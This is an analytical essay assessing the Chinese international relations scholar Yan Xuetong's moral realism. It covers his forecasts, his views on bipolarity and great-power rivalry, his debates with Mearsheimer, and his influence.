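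Krivokhizh and Soboleva also think that the interests of one country guide the theory. It deals almost entirely with a rising state and a superpower, and very little with medium-sized and small states. E-International Relations' *Recent Developments toward a Chinese School of IR Theory* singles out moral realism as perhaps the only Chinese theory intended to be useful for policy. Yan replies that his theory is general and its moral standards are universal. His reply has some force, because a theory is not false just because its author wants his country to succeed, and by Yan's standards China would deserve condemnation if it broke its word. The best way to settle the matter would be to test the theory on cases in which China has no stake, such as America's overtaking of Britain.

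Buzan (2026), in *We Will Need to Be Lucky*, raises a difficulty that would remain even if all these were solved. He agrees that leaders matter, but says Yan has little to say about how good ones reach power or about the circumstances that constrain them. Leaders rise by elections, party manoeuvres, inheritance or force, and Buzan thinks none of these routes reliably selects for virtue. If he is right, the theory can tell a country that it needs better leaders but not how to get them. Buzan also expects wealth and authority to spread so widely that no state will be able to dominate the rest. Moral realism would then explain a kind of succession that no longer takes place. (The article appeared in the journal Yan used to edit, which is to the journal's credit.)

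### The "Chinese School"

Foreign and Chinese scholars often present moral realism as a leading theory of the "Chinese School" of international relations, a label Yan has rejected for two decades. *‘Chinese School’ as an Inappropriate Title* (Yan and Fang, 2024) traces the call for China to have its own theories to a 1987 conference in Shanghai. Young Chinese scholars coined the label around 2000, partly in imitation of the English School, a group of theorists who study the rules and institutions that states share.

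Yan's main opponent in this dispute is Qin Yaqing, whose theory starts from relationships rather than separate states. Yan (2024), in *IR Moral Realism as a Universal Theory*, recalls that he opposed most of his colleagues after a 2004 conference on founding a Chinese School, and argued in a 2006 essay that theories of international relations have no nationality. He also admits that Qin has largely won. In November 2025, Peking University was still introducing Yan as a leading figure in the Chinese School.

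Yan assigns theories to schools by their assumptions, while most outsiders go by source material. On Yan's test, moral realism belongs with the theories of Morgenthau and Waltz and has little in common with Qin's theory or with the philosopher Zhao Tingyang's, which takes the whole world as its unit. In *Debating the Chinese School(s) of IR Theory*, a 2024 forum by Lu, Ren and colleagues, Buzan predicts that foreigners will group Yan, Qin and Zhao together whatever the three of them think, because all draw on Chinese history and philosophy. The forum's introduction warns that a single label could stifle the variety of Chinese work.

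Yan has the better argument about classification. A reader can infer a good deal about a theory's predictions from knowing that it is realist, but very little from knowing that it uses Confucian texts. The national label is still somewhat useful for tracing where ideas came from. Xiong, Peterson and Braumoeller (2024), in *Reconceptualizing International Order*, take a middle position by writing of "Chinese theories" in the plural. They treat each as a general argument while examining the Chinese politics and education that shaped its author.

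### The 2026 essay on knowledge and structure

The dispute has grown more political since Xi called in 2022 for China to build its own system of knowledge. Yan responded in *Knowledge Creation and the Construction of an Independent IR Knowledge System* (2026), written for a journal supervised by the foreign ministry. He complains that scholars hold many conferences on why China needs independent knowledge but produce very little of it. One popular definition requires such knowledge to be rooted in Chinese culture and practice. Yan notes that this would exclude Chinese research on nuclear weapons or European history.

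Yan argues that new knowledge requires scholars who have both the skill and the right to choose their own aims, questions and methods. They must also criticise one another, which he says Chinese scholars do less than American ones. His position differs from the official line, which Ren Xiao (2025) sets out in *Building an Autonomous Chinese Theory of International Relations*, an article for the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. Ren also wants original theory and open debate, but he asks scholars to turn Xi's diplomatic thought into academic concepts. Yan accepts the national goal but leaves the choice of questions to the researcher, a fairly bold position to take in a journal supervised by a ministry.

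Yan then recommends using this freedom to study the people who make decisions. He argues that structure changes too slowly to explain changes in policy over a short period. American policy towards allies shifted sharply when Trump succeeded Joe Biden, although the distribution of power did not change overnight, so the explanation must lie with the leader.

The logic is sound, but it does not count against Waltz. As Kai He (2024) recalls in *Ideal Morality and Realist Interest of Moral Realism*, Waltz said his theory could not explain "why state X made a certain move last Tuesday". He wanted to explain recurring patterns, and a constant is a good candidate for explaining something that stays the same. Yan's rule also works in reverse, since leaders who keep changing are a poor explanation for anything that persists. Rivalry between the United States and China has continued under both Trump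 and Biden, and the growth of Chinese power explains that more easily than any president's character.

The end of the Cold War, the older objection to Waltz, is a better case for Yan because the international system itself changed. Ren argues that policy changes, ideas and domestic conditions ended the conflict without either side first gaining an absolute advantage.

Yan's example of the war against Iran supports his argument less well. He observes that Bill Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama and Biden all negotiated over Iran's nuclear programme, and that only Trump chose war. But Trump did not go to war with Iran in his first term, from 2017 to 2021. By Yan's own rule, Trump's character cannot explain the difference between his two terms, so circumstances must have mattered too. The essay allows for this, since Yan prefers explanations with two interacting causes to those with only one. On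 that view, the leader and the structure each explain part of the outcome, which is a more modest claim than Yan's call to replace one with the other.

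## Forecasts, public arguments and standing

Yan is one of the few international relations scholars to have published dated predictions and later marked them in public. His book *Inertia of History* (2013) predicted what China and the world would look like in 2023. Tsinghua held a seminar on its accuracy on 13 January 2024, and The East is Read translated the review in which Yan reported the result. He counted 298 predictions, two of which he could not check for lack of 2023 data. He judged 243.5 of the other 296 correct, or 82.3 per cent. The half point was for predicting that China and the United States would have the most internet users, because China did but India had overtaken the United States.

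### What the book got wrong

Yan admits he overestimated China's growth and attributes the error to national pride. He also expected China's neighbours to keep hedging, by which he means relying on China for trade and the United States for security. Instead, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines became less cooperative as China grew stronger, and several neighbours moved closer to the United States in trade as well as defence.

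Other errors came from underestimating populism. In December 2023 Yan told *The Paper*, a Shanghai news site, that his biggest surprise was that the United States had become the main force undermining liberal norms, according to excerpts translated by the Substack newsletter csloh. He had assumed that free trade and human rights would still be mainstream norms in 2023. He explained that theorists expect a dominant power to defend the rules it wrote and a rising power to demand changes, so his mistake came from the theory he was using.

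Yan found that his forecasts were more accurate on the relative strength of the major powers, which changes slowly. Many of his errors came from underestimating what leaders would do to keep power, and his examples are Russia's annexation of Crimea and the American trade war with China. These results support Yan's claim that leaders matter, but they are awkward for moral realism because his better forecasts came from the distribution of power, which is Waltz's variable. Yan now advises using structure to predict trends and leaders to predict events. But to predict the trade war in 2013, a forecaster would have needed to know that Trump would take office in 2017 and how he would behave, and Yan's theory offers no way of knowing either.

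### What the score is worth

In Yan's view, a score above 65 per cent shows that a forecaster's methods are sound, and one approaching 85 per cent is close to practical use. He does not explain how he chose these thresholds. He also reported the score on his own predictions, and loosely worded predictions leave some room for judgement in the marking. Every prediction counts equally, so one about the ranking of internet users affects the score as much as one about a war.

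A bigger problem is that Yan compares his score with weather forecasts but not with a simple forecast that existing trends will continue. Suppose a scholar in 2013 predicts whether each of 100 trends will continue until 2023, and 80 of them do. The simple forecast scores 80. If the scholar predicts ten breaks in trend and is right about six, he scores 82, from those six plus 76 of the 90 trends he expected to continue. That is only two points better than the simple forecast. If only 60 of the trends had continued, the simple forecast would have scored 60, and 82 would be impressive. Without the simple forecast's score on Yan's own list, readers can't tell whether his 82.3 per cent is impressive.

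There are reasons to suspect that Yan mostly extended existing trends. He concedes that predictions in line with mainstream opinion add little even when they are right, and he gives as an example the book's prediction that China would pull further ahead of the other major powers. His errors also cluster in 2022 and 2023, as one would expect from this method, since trends become less reliable with time. He recommends weather forecasting as a model for his field, and he could also adopt meteorologists' routine check of whether a forecast beats the assumption that tomorrow will be like today.

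### Two superpowers

Yan's most valuable forecast, by his own standard, was that the world would be bipolar by 2023, because the Chinese government has long called for a multipolar world, as Xi did again in December 2023. Yan repeated the forecast several times before 2023. In *A Bipolar World is More Likely Than a Unipolar or Multipolar One* (2015), he wrote that the world's centre of gravity was moving from Europe to East Asia. In a 2018 interview with a newspaper run by the state news agency Xinhua, partly translated by China Media Project, he called multipolarity impossible but said that China would not catch up with the United States within ten years. In *The Age of Uneasy Peace*, a response to a hostile speech the American vice president gave in October 2018, he described China as the junior superpower.

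Yan's argument that the world is bipolar depends less on how close China is to the United States than on how far both are ahead of everyone else. In *Counter-Globalization and China's Foreign Policy Option*, Yan (2024) puts the American share of world GDP at 24 per cent and China's at 17.7 per cent, with every other major power's share below a quarter of China's. He adds that the Soviet Union also trailed the United States, yet nobody denied that the Cold War was bipolar. He treats multipolarity as a goal that many governments pursue, not as a description of how power is distributed now.

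He is plainly right about economic size, unless the European Union counts as a single power. It is harder to say whether the world is bipolar by his own measure, comprehensive state power, because he cannot put a number on political power. He also cites politicians such as Emmanuel Macron who have described the world as becoming bipolar, but this shows only that the idea has spread. He allows that the gap between China and the United States may grow. If it grew enough, the system would be closer to the unipolar one he thinks has ended.

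Bipolarity is also hard to reconcile with Yan's case for alliances, because Waltz's reasons for thinking a bipolar world stable imply that allies matter little in it. Yet Yan regards America's larger number of allies as a real disadvantage for China. He can hold both views only if superpowers now need partners for something other than defence, such as markets and technical standards.

### Rivalry short of war

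Yan believes that China's rise makes competition with the United States inevitable, but that the two governments can choose where to compete, and that their choice affects how long the present order lasts. In the December 2023 interview he estimated that great powers that prefer war would overturn the order within a few years. If they tried to spread their ideologies instead, they would fight more proxy wars, and the order might last ten years or more. If they competed through technological innovation, it could last twenty years or more. These are rough guesses, but they explain why he wants to keep ideology out of the rivalry.

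He made the case at length in October 2020, three months after the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, had called for an ideological coalition against China. *How to Prevent Ideological Disputes* argues that very few governments share China's political system, so a contest between systems would give Washington a ready-made coalition. It would also lead to proxy wars, which Yan considers the defining feature of the Cold War. He therefore advises China to ignore American criticism, not to criticise other countries' systems, and to stop comparing them with its own, even though China was then handling the pandemic better than most countries. His main precedent is 1989, when Western countries imposed sanctions on China. Deng Xiaoping told Richard Nixon that states should deal with each other based on strategic interests, and relations with the West had recovered by 1993.

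Yan presents all this as existing policy and quotes Party documents throughout. The essay's translator, David Ownby, reads it as a protest against "Wolf Warrior" diplomacy, the combative style that Chinese diplomats had adopted that year. Ownby also notes that Yan leaves out China's quieter efforts to gain influence abroad, such as its United Front work, the Party's cultivation of sympathetic groups. The omission matters because foreign governments will judge whether China exports its politics by its actions as well as its words.

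Yan expects peace, but makes an exception for Taiwan. MEMRI (2021), an American institute that translates foreign media, reports that in a 2021 essay he ruled out a "hot war" unless Taiwan declared independence, in which case China might have no choice but to take the island by force. He has become more confident since. At the June 2025 briefing for the World Peace Forum, he predicted no war in East Asia for five years. A year later, according to *Why East Asia could be the new centre for peace* (Wang, 2026), he told reporters that global security would worsen over the next five years whatever came of American talks with Iran, but that East Asia's peace had firmer foundations than Europe's.

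The first of these predictions was soon in doubt. In July 2025, a month after Yan made it, Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days along their border, with artillery and air strikes, and dozens of people died. He could argue that this was too small to be a war, since many researchers require a thousand battle deaths. But in the same briefing he counted 11 European wars in 30 years and included Greece and Turkey, which came close to fighting in 1996 but did not. He may still be right about the larger danger, a war over Taiwan. His argument is mainly that the region has been peaceful since 1991, but a long peace is weak evidence about a rare event that would probably start with a sudden political decision.

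### Digital technology and AI

In 2018 Yan thought that countries might regroup along ideological lines, but by 2020 he expected digital technology to matter more. In *Bipolar rivalry in the early digital age*, Yan (2020) argues that digital technology has replaced ideology as the main driver of great-power competition because it offers new ways to protect a country, make it rich and win it support abroad. That autumn he told a Harvard audience that labels such as "the West" would vanish and that people would speak instead of "digitalized" and "under-connected" countries, according to the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Bipolar Rivalry in the Digital Age*. He reasons that people create data when they use digital services, and companies collect and analyse the data to sell more services, which produce more data. The country that runs this cycle best gets richer faster. He thinks ideological expansion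 is no longer worthwhile because changing another country's government does not speed up the cycle. In 2024 he added that tools like ChatGPT let one person produce as much as a factory. But he went too far at Harvard in suggesting that troops, bases and navies no longer define national security, as Russia showed when it invaded Ukraine with a large army little more than a year later.

Yan has written little about AI safety. His recent comments treat AI as a source of wealth, military power and uncertainty, and do not address whether people can control it. At the June 2026 briefing he named AI and Trump's changeability as the two main influences on world order over the next year or two. *专家称AI正划定国际新秩序* (2026), a short item in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, reports that he expected AI to produce a new classification of countries by technical capability within ten years. The Chinese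 news site ifeng reported a more specific argument from the same briefing, that unmanned weapons reduce the stronger side's casualties and so make it more willing to strike first, which leads other states to arm themselves for fear of such a strike. This is a plausible account of an arms race, though it concerns casualties more than the intelligence of the weapons.

### The debates with Mearsheimer

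John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago, perhaps the best-known living realist, has debated Yan in China three times, in 2013, in 2019 and at Tsinghua on 10 October 2024. Mearsheimer calls him "arguably the most important IR scholar in China".

Yan and Mearsheimer disagree most deeply about what leaders can change. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer argued that no state can be sure of another's intentions, so each great power tries to dominate its own region to be safe. On this view, China will try to push the United States out of Asia, and the United States will resist, whoever governs either country. Yan agrees that the two will compete, but he thinks a well-led China can do so peacefully and win other states' trust. Mearsheimer could reply that a trustworthy leader may have an untrustworthy successor. Yan's own complaints about Trump strengthen this reply.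 If one election can reverse American policy, other governments have reason to discount any leader's promises, including a Chinese leader's.

On the Middle East, both men set aside structural explanations and look to American domestic politics. Mearsheimer, with Stephen Walt, has long argued that a pro-Israel lobby steers American policy away from the national interest. At the 2025 briefing, Yan doubted that lobbyists could win over a whole society. He gave more weight to a culture of sympathy for past Jewish suffering. He said Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had created this culture, but admitted that he could not explain how it worked. That sympathy is much older than Netanyahu's career. Yan also told the reporters that Netanyahu had got Congress to pass the Antisemitism Awareness Act, when only the House of Representatives had passed it. His doubt about the lobby is reasonable,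 but his explanation is weaker than Mearsheimer and Walt's.

### Reputation and influence

Tsinghua University reports that the American magazine *Foreign Policy* named Yan one of the world's top 100 public intellectuals in 2008, that he has been a foreign member of the Russian Academy of Sciences since 2019, and that the University of Piraeus in Greece gave him an award for moral realism in 2022. The publisher Elsevier has included him in its annual list of the most cited Chinese researchers since 2014. He was the only political scientist on that list, according to *Implications of China-US Competition in the Digital Age*, a speaker's biography from the Institute of Chinese Studies in Delhi. The *Foreign Policy* list mostly reflects public prominence. Elsevier's list is better evidence that other scholars use his work, although scholars also cite work they reject.

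The label "liberal hawk" combines two descriptions that observers often apply to Yan separately. Ownby places him among Chinese liberals, who are optimistic about China but less enthusiastic about the Party. Ownby also quotes a 2019 review by Pär Nyrén, which mentions Yan's "reputation as a hardliner" but argues that he is no apologist for the political system. "Hawk" fits his call for alliances and his willingness to consider force over Taiwan, but it fits poorly with his advice that China avoid a new cold war, play down ideological disputes and put good relations with its neighbours first. "Liberal" describes his domestic politics better than his theory, since he tells forecasters to rely on realism and avoid liberalism.

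Evidence of influence on Chinese policy is much weaker. Yan's years at CICIR, his advisory posts and his access to state media, including a role as adviser to the state broadcaster CCTV, show that he could get his views to officials. Evidence that he influenced them would be a policy that changed after he had argued for the change, preferably one that others had not already proposed. His advice on ideology fails that test, because the government had stated the same position in July 2020, before his essay appeared. His call in December 2023 to put neighbouring countries at the forefront of diplomacy is a slightly better candidate, since Xi held a high-level conference on relations with neighbours in April 2025. But Xi had held a similar one in 2013.

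The government has kept its own positions where Yan clearly differs from it. It still calls for a multipolar world. Yan urged it for years to drop non-alignment, but in 2024 he still described non-alignment as China's principle, and China's only mutual defence treaty is the one it signed with North Korea in 1961.
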